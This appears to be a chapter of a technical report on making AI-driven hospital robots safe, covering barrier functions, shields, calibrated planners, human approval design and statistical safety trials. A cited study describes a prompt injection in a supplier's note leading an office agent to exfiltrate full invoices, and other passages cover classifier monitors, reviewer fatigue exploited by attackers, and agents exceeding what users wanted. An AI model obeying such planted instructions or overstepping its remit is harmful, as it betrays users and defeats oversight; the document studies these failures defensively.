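If a person walks at 1.5 metres per second, the robot needs 3.36 metres of free space to drive at full speed. It must have stopped by the time the person is 0.6 metres away, because the person covers 0.3 metres during the reaction time and the margin is another 0.3 metres.

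### Control barrier functions

A filter that acts only at the limit makes the robot brake suddenly, which is bad for whatever it is carrying. A control barrier function makes it slow down earlier and more smoothly. For a person standing still, the stopping condition gives the spare distance

h = d − m − vτ − v²/2a

The robot is safe as long as h is at least 0. At 0.6 metres per second and 1 metre from the person, h is 0.4 metres. The filter allows h to shrink, but less and less quickly as it approaches 0:

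ḣ ≥ −γh

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and γ is a positive number that the builder chooses. If γ is 1 per second, a spare distance of 0.4 metres may shrink by at most 0.4 metres per second, and one of 0.1 metres by at most 0.1 metres per second. At h = 0 the distance must not shrink, so it never becomes negative. A function h is a control barrier function if, in every state where h ≥ 0, the machine has at least one command that satisfies the inequality.

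The robot's command is its acceleration, u, which is negative when it brakes. As the robot drives towards the person, d falls at rate v, so ḣ = −v − u(τ + v/a). The inequality therefore becomes

u ≤ (γh − v)/(τ + v/a)

At 1 metre and 0.6 metres per second, with γ = 1, this gives −0.25, so the robot has to slow down by at least 0.25 metres per second squared. If it were still moving at 0.6 metres per second when 0.6 metres away, it would have to brake at 0.75 metres per second squared. While h is at least 0, the formula never requires braking harder than 1 metre per second squared, which is the most the brakes can provide, so h is a control barrier function for this robot. Choosing γ = 2 would let the robot keep accelerating slightly at 1 metre, but then it would have to brake harder later.

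A simpler choice, h = d − m, would not work, because a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second and 0.5 metres from a person would have a positive h even though it needs 0.72 metres to brake.

When several commands satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the controller's command. For a robot that can steer as well as brake, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step, with one inequality for each nearby person or obstacle.

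### Reachability analysis and shields

Finding h is easy for a robot driving straight at someone, but harder when the robot can turn and people approach from the side. Reachability analysis calculates the safe region directly from a model of how the robot moves. A program divides the possible distances and speeds into small cells and marks those in which the moving robot touches the person. It then marks every cell from which all available commands lead to a marked cell, and repeats this until it finds no more. The robot can avoid contact from any cell that remains unmarked.

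For a robot that can only brake, with no delay or margin, this analysis gives the same braking distance of 0.72 metres at 1.2 metres per second. If the robot can also swerve, the analysis may show that it can still avoid someone 0.6 metres ahead. A filter based on this larger safe region would interrupt the robot less often. Desai and colleagues used reachability tools to design the drone's safe controller and to calculate where it had to take over.

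The number of cells grows quickly with the number of quantities in the model. With 100 values for each, distance and speed need 10,000 cells, but six quantities need a trillion. For larger models, engineers can train a neural network, called a learned certificate, to act as the control barrier function. A verifier then searches for a state in which the network's value is positive while the robot is touching someone, or in which no available command satisfies the inequality. Each counterexample is added to the training data, and training continues until the verifier proves that none remain. The certificate then holds throughout the region the verifier checked, but only if the actual movement matches the model. The verifier may also run out of time before it completes a proof.

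A shield applies the same idea to a finite list of states and actions. Suppose a robot must always have enough charge to return to its charger, and each section of corridor uses 1 per cent of the battery. When the robot is seven sections from the charger with 7 per cent left, the shield blocks it from moving further away, because it would then be eight sections away with 6 per cent. A check for an empty battery would trigger only once the robot had stopped in the corridor. *SOTER* has a similar module that lands the drone when its charge might otherwise fall below what a landing from the maximum height requires.

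A shield can also enforce rules about the order of actions, such as locking the drawer before driving off, because engineers can write these rules in temporal logic and compute the permitted actions in advance. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), such approaches can give guarantees about long-term behaviour as well as the next action.

The choice between the methods depends mainly on the machine and on the model the builder has:

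| Method | When to prefer it | What the builder needs |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex switch | The machine has one reliable emergency manoeuvre, such as stopping or landing | A verified safe controller and a rule for switching |
| Control barrier function | The machine should slow down or turn smoothly, with as few changes to its commands as possible | A suitable h and a model of movement |
| Reachability analysis | The movement is complicated but involves few quantities | A model of movement and time to compute before use |
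| Shield | The rules concern separate steps, such as doors, drawers and charging | A finite model of states and actions |

A builder can combine these methods. The hospital robot could use a shield for its drawer and battery, a control barrier function for its speed, and an emergency brake that works even if both programs crash.

### Robots that take instructions in ordinary language

A robot can drive safely to the wrong destination if its planner chooses badly. Suppose a nurse asks the robot to take a parcel "to the patient by the window", and the ward has windows beside beds 12 and 14. The planner gives bed 12 a probability of 0.55, bed 14 a probability of 0.38, and bed 21 a probability of 0.05. The robot should ask the nurse which bed to go to, but the builder needs a rule for when two options are close enough to justify a question.

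Conformal prediction gives such a rule without assuming that the planner's probabilities are accurate. The builder collects 99 typical requests, has staff mark the right answer to each, and records the probability the planner gave that answer. To include the right answer 95 per cent of the time, the builder takes the fifth-lowest of the 99 probabilities as the threshold. If the threshold is 0.2, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. It acts if only one option is left. In the example it keeps beds 12 and 14, so it asks.

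The guarantee holds if the new request is of the same kind as the 99. When all 100 requests are ranked by the probability the planner gives to the right answer, the new one is then equally likely to take any place. Its probability falls below the threshold only if it is among the lowest five, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time.

In 2023 Ren and colleagues applied this method to robot planners in a system called KnowNo, and tested it in simulation and on real robots. A language model proposes several next steps and gives a probability for each. For longer tasks, the researchers calibrate on whole plans, scoring each plan by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step in it. This makes the guarantee cover the whole plan, whereas a separate 95 per cent guarantee for each of 50 steps would give almost no assurance about the plan as a whole.

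Even so, 95 per cent is low for medicines. With 200 requests a day, the robot could leave out the right bed up to ten times a day on average, and if only one wrong option remained, it would act without asking. Raising the figure to 99.9 per cent takes at least 999 marked requests, and the threshold would then be the lowest probability among them. One badly misread request could push the threshold close to 0, and the robot would ask about almost everything. The same happens if the planner's confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, a weakness that Rabanser and colleagues found in many agents. The guarantee also averages over all requests, so the planner could do well on linen and badly on insulin. The guarantee no longer applies if the hospital opens a children's ward whose requests differ from those in the sample.

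General rules can catch some bad plans before the robot moves. "Never obstruct an emergency" is too vague for a program to check, but a separate language model can translate it into a formula for a particular building. If the map shows that corridor B leads to the resuscitation room, the rule might become G ¬(stopped in corridor B), where G means "always" and ¬ means "not". A checker can then reject any plan that has the robot wait there. The translating model should receive the rules and the map but not the nurse's request or any delivery note, so that nobody can use those to make the model drop a rule. Staff should review the formulas, because the translation can be wrong.

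Some robots have no written plan to check because they use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) reviews research on authorising such actions at run time. *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (2025) adapts the constrained generation used for program code. While the model is choosing its next movements, the software predicts where they would take the robot and steers the model towards movements that satisfy a temporal-logic specification, such as the hospital's speed rule. This changes the model's choice as little as possible and avoids having to generate a complete movement before rejecting it. The robot provably meets the specification, but only if it moves as the software assumes. HardFlow, which MIT researchers describe in WebWire's *New method enables AI for safety-critical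 situations*, is also meant to make generative models obey strict limits, without retraining them.

A detector can also check for signs that a vision-language-action model is failing. The builder scores how unusual the model's internal signals look at each moment of a trip, and records the highest score from each of 99 successful trips. If the robot stops whenever a score exceeds the fifth-highest of these, conformal prediction limits false alarms to 5 per cent of successful trips. However, the calculation uses no failed trips, so it doesn't limit how many failures the detector will miss. The builder has to measure that separately by making the robot fail on purpose, for example by covering a camera or moving a bed.

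### When the measurements or the model are wrong

The safety filter relies on a distance measurement and a braking rate, and either may be wrong. If a person is standing 0.6 metres away but the detector reports 0.9 metres, the filter permits a speed of 0.91 metres per second instead of 0.6 metres per second. The robot then travels 0.18 metres before it starts braking and another 0.42 metres while braking, which uses up the whole margin, so it stops just as it reaches the person.

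Other errors have different effects, as the cases below show. In each case, the person really is 0.6 metres away, and the robot is moving at the highest speed the filter permits when it starts to react. In the wet-floor case, the brakes work half as well as the filter assumes.

| Situation | Distance reported | Speed permitted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct distance, dry floor | 0.6 m | 0.60 m/s | Stops 0.30 m away |
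| Distance 0.3 m too high, dry floor | 0.9 m | 0.91 m/s | Stops on reaching the person |
| Distance 0.4 m too high, dry floor | 1.0 m | 1.00 m/s | Hits the person at 0.45 m/s |
| Correct distance, wet floor | 0.6 m | 0.60 m/s | Stops 0.12 m away |
| Distance 0.3 m too high, wet floor | 0.9 m | 0.91 m/s | Hits the person at 0.65 m/s |
| Person not detected | None | 1.20 m/s | Hits the person at 1.20 m/s |

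Neither the 0.3-metre error nor the wet floor causes a collision alone, but together they do, so testing one fault at a time would miss the problem. A fixed margin also protects less at higher speeds. A robot moving at 1.2 metres per second that starts to react at the permitted distance of 1.26 metres would stop in time on a dry floor, but on a wet one it would hit the person at 0.65 metres per second.

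As with the speed rule, the builder can allow for the detector's largest expected error, here by subtracting 0.3 metres from each reading, which leaves the whole margin for other errors. The builder can also base the filter on wet-floor braking at all times. The robot would then need 1.98 metres of free space to drive at full speed, even without the detector correction, so it would drive more slowly on most trips.

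Neither correction helps if the detector misses the person completely, so the filter needs another source of distances. A laser scanner can provide them. It can't distinguish a patient from a linen trolley, but the robot should avoid hitting either. If the filter always uses the smaller of the scanner's distance and the detector's, both have to be wrong before the robot drives too fast. This is less likely but still possible, since many scanners sweep only one horizontal plane and can miss a wheelchair's footrest below it.

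A verified program with a single sensor has no such second source. AdaCore's *MARS Rover GNC* (2026) describes a small demonstration rover whose only sensor is a sonar. The company says it used the programming language SPARK to prove that the rover can't collide with anything. That proof depends on the sonar's readings being accurate, and a soft curtain that absorbs sound could look like open space.

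### When no command is safe

In a crowded corridor, there may be no command that satisfies every inequality. If one person walks towards the robot's front and another towards its back, the first inequality may require it to reverse while the second forbids reversing. The builder has to decide in advance that stopping takes priority in such cases, since the specification forbids contact only while the robot is moving.

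The filter can also stop the robot too often. If it assumes that anyone may walk towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, a porter standing half a metre away is enough to keep the robot from moving. The robot could spend the busiest hours of the day stuck in the corridor, and staff might turn off the filter as a result. The builder could allow the robot to creep forward at 0.1 metres per second when people are close, but would then have to accept light contact and show that it wouldn't injure a frail patient.

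Stopping can also be dangerous if the robot blocks a lift doorway or the path of an emergency team. One safe controller might then need to stop the robot while another needs to move it out of the way. Desai and colleagues prove that separate SOTER modules can work together when each controls different outputs, but leave coordinating the modules' switches for future work.

### Hazards that distance cannot express

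Cognizant's *Can We Build the Law Into How Robots Act?* (2026) points out that the same movement can be allowed or forbidden depending on what happened earlier. A map of obstacles does not contain this information. For example, a hospital robot may enter an isolation room only after a nurse has authorised it, though an emergency may override that rule. If the robot has blocked a fire door, it must clear the door.

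Cognizant's researchers built a robot planner that uses a learned world model to predict the result of each possible action. The planner extracts the legally relevant facts from each prediction and removes actions that a set of encoded laws forbids. Its logic can handle exceptions, conflicting rules and duties that arise after a violation. Cognizant reports that the robot broke substantially fewer rules in simulation. The researchers consider two problems unsolved. The planner can apply the rules correctly to a situation that its sensors have misread, and someone has to turn abstract judgements into exact physical limits, such as how many centimetres of space count as keeping a fire door clear.

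Suppose the robot brings one patient's insulin to another patient. It keeps its distance from everyone, brakes on time and stops beside the bed, so h never falls below 0. To prevent this mistake, the builder can add a rule that the drawer unlocks only if the code on the patient's wristband matches the order. But if the pharmacist has put the wrong vial in the drawer, the code still matches, the drawer opens, and the patient gets the wrong medication unless the nurse reads the label.

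## Designing human supervision that catches errors

If the robot supplies the wrong vial, the nurse is the last check, and she may well miss the error. She has other patients, the robot is nearly always right, and she has to approve so many routine steps on screen that she may stop reading them. Her approval catches errors some of the time, but until someone measures how often, the hospital can't count it as assurance.

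### Measuring what a reviewer catches

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means accepting wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting right output. A common cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to stop looking for contrary evidence once a machine has made a suggestion.

Ordinary approval records can't reveal overreliance, because nobody knows which of the approved actions were wrong. Researchers therefore mix requests they know to be wrong with requests they know to be right, and count how many of each people approve. Both counts matter, because a reviewer could avoid approving any wrong requests by rejecting everything, including the right ones.

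Suppose the hospital robot takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of which would be harmful, and the nurse has to approve each one. She catches 80 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly stops 5 per cent of the other 990. That makes 8 justified stops and about 50 unjustified ones, so only 14 per cent of her stops are justified. Six times out of seven, she holds up a delivery, looks into it and finds nothing wrong. She may never hear about the two harmful actions she let through. Her experience teaches her that she is too cautious, and she may start to approve more quickly. Here she is compared with a less attentive nurse and with one who approves everything:

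| Nurse | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped | Stops that were justified | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 8 of 10 | 49.5 of 990 | 14% | 94.9% |
| Less attentive | 4 of 10 | 9.9 of 990 | 29% | 98.4% |
| Approves everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 990 | – | 99.0% |

The less attentive nurse lets six harmful actions through instead of two, yet a larger share of her stops are justified and a larger share of her decisions are correct. The nurse who approves everything makes the most correct decisions. When harmful actions are this rare, the hospital has to measure separately what share of them the nurse catches and how many harmless actions she stops.

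### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Across 370 results, people with an AI system did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

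People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In experiments that used the same screens for different tasks, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to overrule it.

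This is a reason to ask the nurse only about things she knows better than the robot does. She can tell whether the patient in bed 12 is due any insulin, but she would be guessing if she had to approve a braking distance.

The combination also did worse on tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), and "approve or stop" is such a task. On creative tasks such as writing, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19) but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average effect was positive but also uncertain.

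The experiments varied widely, and all predate today's agents. Their scores also measure overall performance, which may not be what matters most to a hospital. A nurse who stops 50 harmless deliveries a day lowers the robot's average performance, but she may be well worth having if she also stops eight actions that would have hurt someone.

### Explanations, stated doubts and thinking first

Developers often try to help reviewers by having the system explain its output. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was right. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the system's confidence had a significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

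*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which a language model's explanations alone increased people's reliance on both its correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which stated uncertainty led people to think more deliberately and rely less on wrong advice. But it can also lead people to reject correct advice. Suppose the robot's planner gets 90 requests in 100 right and the nurse accepts all its plans. If a warning on every screen makes her reject one plan in five at random, she accepts 8 wrong plans instead of 10 but also rejects 18 right ones.

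*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also describes a randomised experiment with 400 people that tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in some conditions, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly relying on the system. Like the confidence scores that Rabanser and colleagues tested, a warning can help the nurse choose between plans only if it appears more often on the wrong ones.

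Buçinca and colleagues, also in 2021, tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing them the system's. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. In the robot's case, the nurse would enter the bed number on the screen before seeing the planner's choice, and the software would compare the two. Few nurses would tolerate this step for every load of linen, so the hospital should reserve it for riskier actions such as handing over insulin.

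### Showing what an action will lead to

An approval screen can also leave out the fact the reviewer most needs. The prompt "Unlock the drawer at bed 12?" looks routine, but ten minutes earlier the pharmacist may have loaded that drawer with a vial for bed 14.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in office work. In one example, a user lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine by itself.

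The team gave each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and 12 requests to decide on, half of which broke the user's instructions:

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
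| The details, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The last screen showed a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" directly above the buttons, with links to the steps that supported it. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. After statistical adjustment, the last screen was 7.9 percentage points better than the plain log, but the 95 per cent credible interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so the new arrangement may not have helped. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people did equally badly with both screens and approved 7 of 30.

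These figures probably overstate how well reviewers would do in practice, because half of the requests were forbidden, whereas the nurse would see one harmful action in 100. The better screens would also take her 33 seconds per approval, so 1,000 approvals a day would take more than nine hours.

The statement of the combined effect must come from a source the agent can't influence. Hossain and colleagues used software that records what the agent does and traces each file back to its origins, without relying on the agent's account. In a separate test, the software detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. The screen wouldn't warn the nurse about violations the software missed, and the lack of a warning might reassure her.

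### Approval fatigue

Much of the evidence on how people handle permission requests comes from programmers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of the coding agent's requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, since a perfect nurse in the example above would approve 99 per cent of the robot's actions. Anthropic's more informative evidence comes from an experiment in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

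The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer who was. Anthropic published the result while announcing that an automated classifier would replace most permission requests, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. But the decline within sessions is worrying for the hospital. With 1,000 requests spread over an eight-hour shift, the nurse would reach her fiftieth in 24 minutes. If her catch rate then fell to 5 per cent, she would stop about one harmful action every two days.

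Fatigue has causes besides the number of requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goals while also judging the agent's steps. Many requests also give users too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users approved actions automatically, which some did to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks harmless, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

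*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. The robot's builder should therefore not let the software use the nurse's past approvals to learn which drawers it may open without asking. Attackers may also try to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries, according to Google DeepMind work cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

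Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. It is a separate model that sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. The testers refused only six dangerous commands that the classifier would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6 per cent, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

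The classifier also makes mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17 per cent. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

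### Asking about fewer actions

The hospital could use a filter to clear routine actions and send only the riskier ones to the nurse. Suppose it sends her 100 of the 1,000 actions, including 9 of the 10 harmful ones. If she still catches 80 per cent of the harmful actions she sees and wrongly stops 5 per cent of the harmless ones, she makes about 7 justified stops and 5 unjustified ones, so 61 per cent of her stops are justified. At 33 seconds per action, her reviews take 55 minutes a day.

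But the filter has let one harmful action through, so she now stops an average of 7.2 a day instead of 8. To get back to 8, she would have to catch 89 per cent of the remaining nine. The filter also makes the ward safer if fatigue had already pushed her catch rate on the full thousand below 72 per cent, which seems likely given Anthropic's experiment.

Showing people fewer prompts does not necessarily make them stricter. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

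| How permissions worked | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when the person was asked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person decided every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% | 142 s |
| A model cleared some actions and the person decided the rest | 10.0 | 54% | 46% | 120 s |
| The person set rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% | 67% | 129 s |

The people in the last row could set "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under this design, only 15 ran automatically.

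The study has limits. Yan first assigned people at random but later recruited extra participants only for the group with rules. The study counted an action as unrequested even if the participant might have welcomed it, and nearly everyone was happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm the flight. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone. The results still suggest that the hospital should write the "never" rules for its drug store itself, because nurses will probably put off the decision if they can.

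People seem to check plans more carefully than individual requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of those users were probably refining what they wanted rather than spotting a danger, and nobody planted errors in the plans to test whether users would catch them. But a plan gives the nurse a better chance of seeing a mistake. "Take insulin from the pharmacy to bed 12 and unlock the drawer there" shows her the whole errand before the robot leaves. She would make one decision per trip instead of five, or 200 a day for 200 trips. The software would have to stop the robot if it departed from an approved plan.

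Users can also let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. However, users most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction, or because the agent was slow or doing too much, so the figures are weak evidence of whether people would notice a rare, dangerous action.

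Intervening late works only if someone can undo the action. Claude Code's automatic mode allows edits to a project's files without a check, because developers can review the changes and restore the old version. Likewise, if the robot leaves linen at the wrong bed, it can go back for it, so the nurse need not approve linen deliveries. If each vial travels in a sealed bag, a wrong delivery can be reversed until someone breaks the seal. The hospital can then ask for the nurse's full attention at that moment, and have her read the label and enter the dose before the screen shows the order.

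Whatever design the hospital chooses, it can measure how well nurses catch errors by planting some of its own. The screen might occasionally show the wrong bed number for a delivery, and the robot would not make that delivery until someone had corrected the number. If nurses caught 40 of 50 such errors, their true catch rate would probably lie between 67 and 89 per cent.

### Reviewing proofs and evidence

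The engineers who verify the robot's controller also need people to review its specification. Salehi Fathabadi argues in *The Trust-Safety Divide* that almost nobody outside formal methods can do this. A railway operator doesn't understand temporal logic, a hospital administrator can't interpret a formal model, and an inspector struggles with a theorem prover's output.

That is a position paper without an experiment, but part of its claim has experimental support. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods, to judge whether sets of temporal-logic rules would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a simple game of capture the flag. On average, participants judged 45 per cent of these specifications correctly. They tended to call specifications valid, so they did worse on the faulty ones. Accepting a faulty specification is more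 dangerous than rejecting a valid one, because if a reviewer accepts a faulty speed rule, engineers will go on to prove that the robot obeys it.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is funding work on better tools for writing and auditing specifications. Ammann wants people and AI systems to write specifications together, moving back and forth between ordinary language, diagrams and formulas. The auditing tools are meant to show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, as well as where particular choices came from and which parts most need scrutiny, so that a small team can oversee a much larger group of agents. The programme's thesis doesn't report tests of whether such tools help reviewers catch more mistakes.

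For the robot's braking proof, a tool of this kind might show a hospital inspector three things instead of a formula:

- **The claim:** the robot stops before it touches a person who is standing still.
- **The assumptions:** the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared or more, which engineers measured on a dry floor, and the detector never overstates a distance by more than 0.3 metres.
- **A failure:** on a wet floor, a robot that starts at 1.2 metres per second could hit the person at 0.65.

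The inspector can't check the proof, but she doesn't need to if the proof checker is sound. She may know facts that the engineers might not, such as that cleaners mop the ward every morning. Someone still has to make sure that the English sentences match the formulas. The builder can also test the display as researchers test approval screens, for example by doubling the stated braking rate in some copies and counting how many inspectors notice the mismatch with the measurements.

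Some requirements, such as "the screen must show a warning prominently", can't be written as formulas. For these, *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (Matsakis, 2026) proposes an evidence file. An AI agent judges whether the software meets the requirement, then records its reasoning and every input it relied on, such as a particular function or test. Each time someone changes the software, an ordinary program checks that the file exists and that the recorded inputs are still accurate. If an input has changed, the check fails and the agent has to reconsider.

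Suppose the robot's screen must make it obvious which patient a vial is for. The evidence file might include the screen's layout code, a picture of the screen and the agent's argument that the patient's name is large enough. If a developer later shrinks the name to make room for a map, the check fails, even though every test may still pass. Other agents can reread old files and look for mistakes, so Matsakis expects the software to get closer to its requirements as models improve. His tool, Habeas Codicem, also tells the agent to ask a person before it edits a requirement.

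No program checks the reasoning in the file. An agent could cite the right layout code and still be wrong about what a nurse will notice, and Matsakis gives no figures for how often that happens. A fluent argument may also make a reviewer more likely to agree, as explanations did in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. The hospital could guard against this by showing the reviewer the picture of the screen and asking her whose vial it is before she reads why the agent thinks the answer is obvious.

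## Testing the whole system and arguing that it is safe enough

The hospital has to judge the robot as a whole, with its planner, detector, brakes and nurse working together. The most direct way is to run it many times and count the failures.

The limit of 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 clean trips follows from a general rule. After n independent trips without a collision, the chance of a collision on each trip is at most about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence (the 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded). To show that the robot hits someone on no more than 1 trip in 10,000, the hospital needs about 30,000 clean trips, or 150 days at 200 trips a day.

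A trial that allows one collision needs about 47,000 trips to support the same limit, and one that allows two needs about 63,000. The hospital should choose one of these plans before it starts, because extending a trial each time it goes badly gives an unsafe robot extra chances to pass. If engineers change the software after a collision, the count should normally start again, because the earlier trips tested the old version.

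Good robots can fail such a trial too. A robot that has a collision on 1 trip in 100,000 is ten times safer than the limit, but it still has a 26 per cent chance of hitting someone during 30,000 trips. To have a 95 per cent chance of finishing the trial without a collision, a robot has to be almost 60 times safer than the limit.

The trial also has to resemble later use. A 150-day trial that starts in April, for example, ends before winter, when visitors bring snow in on their boots. AI developers have the same problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company let its staff use a model built for long tasks, the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from those failures. It now advises that test tasks should match real use in variety and length.

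### Rates too low to test

Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Confirming that by testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. Butler and Finelli of NASA made this argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also ruled out installing several separately written versions of a program and multiplying their failure rates as a way around this problem. The multiplication assumes that the versions fail independently, which testing can't confirm at such low rates either.

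Aviation relies heavily on evidence about how engineers built an aircraft's software. They trace every requirement to the code that implements it and apply stricter checks to programs whose failure could bring down the aircraft.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same calculation for self-driving cars. The United States then had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Showing that a self-driving car was no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and any change to the software during that time would weaken the result.

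### What 271 million miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 82 per cent fewer with any injury and 93 per cent fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt.

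Those percentages imply that Waymo's cars had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With only 3 crashes, the true rate is uncertain, but if the human figure is right, the reduction is probably between 85 and 99 per cent.

The figures for individual cities need more careful reading. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over that distance, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have none about 15 per cent of the time. Waymo's cars also had none in Los Angeles, but over 67.1 million miles, in which human drivers would have had about 10. The chance that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have none over that distance is roughly 1 in 20,000.

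Waymo has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies only if nobody dies. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes alone, so it doesn't yet make one. As partial evidence, it offers simulations of past crashes. In simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

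Waymo carries out the analysis itself, but it publishes the data, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The comparison has other limits:

- It covers surface streets and leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.
- It doesn't adjust for the time of day.
- The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. In a separate study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, though, Waymo still had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than people driving recent models.
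- It combines every version of the software that Waymo has used.

The last of these matters most to a buyer, who will get the next version. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a new release would have to drive about 14 million miles without one to show that it was no worse. It would have to drive those miles on public roads, after someone had already judged it safe enough. Waymo bases that judgement on tests of each release and a written safety case, and later checks it against crash data.

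### Comparing two controllers in a few dozen trials

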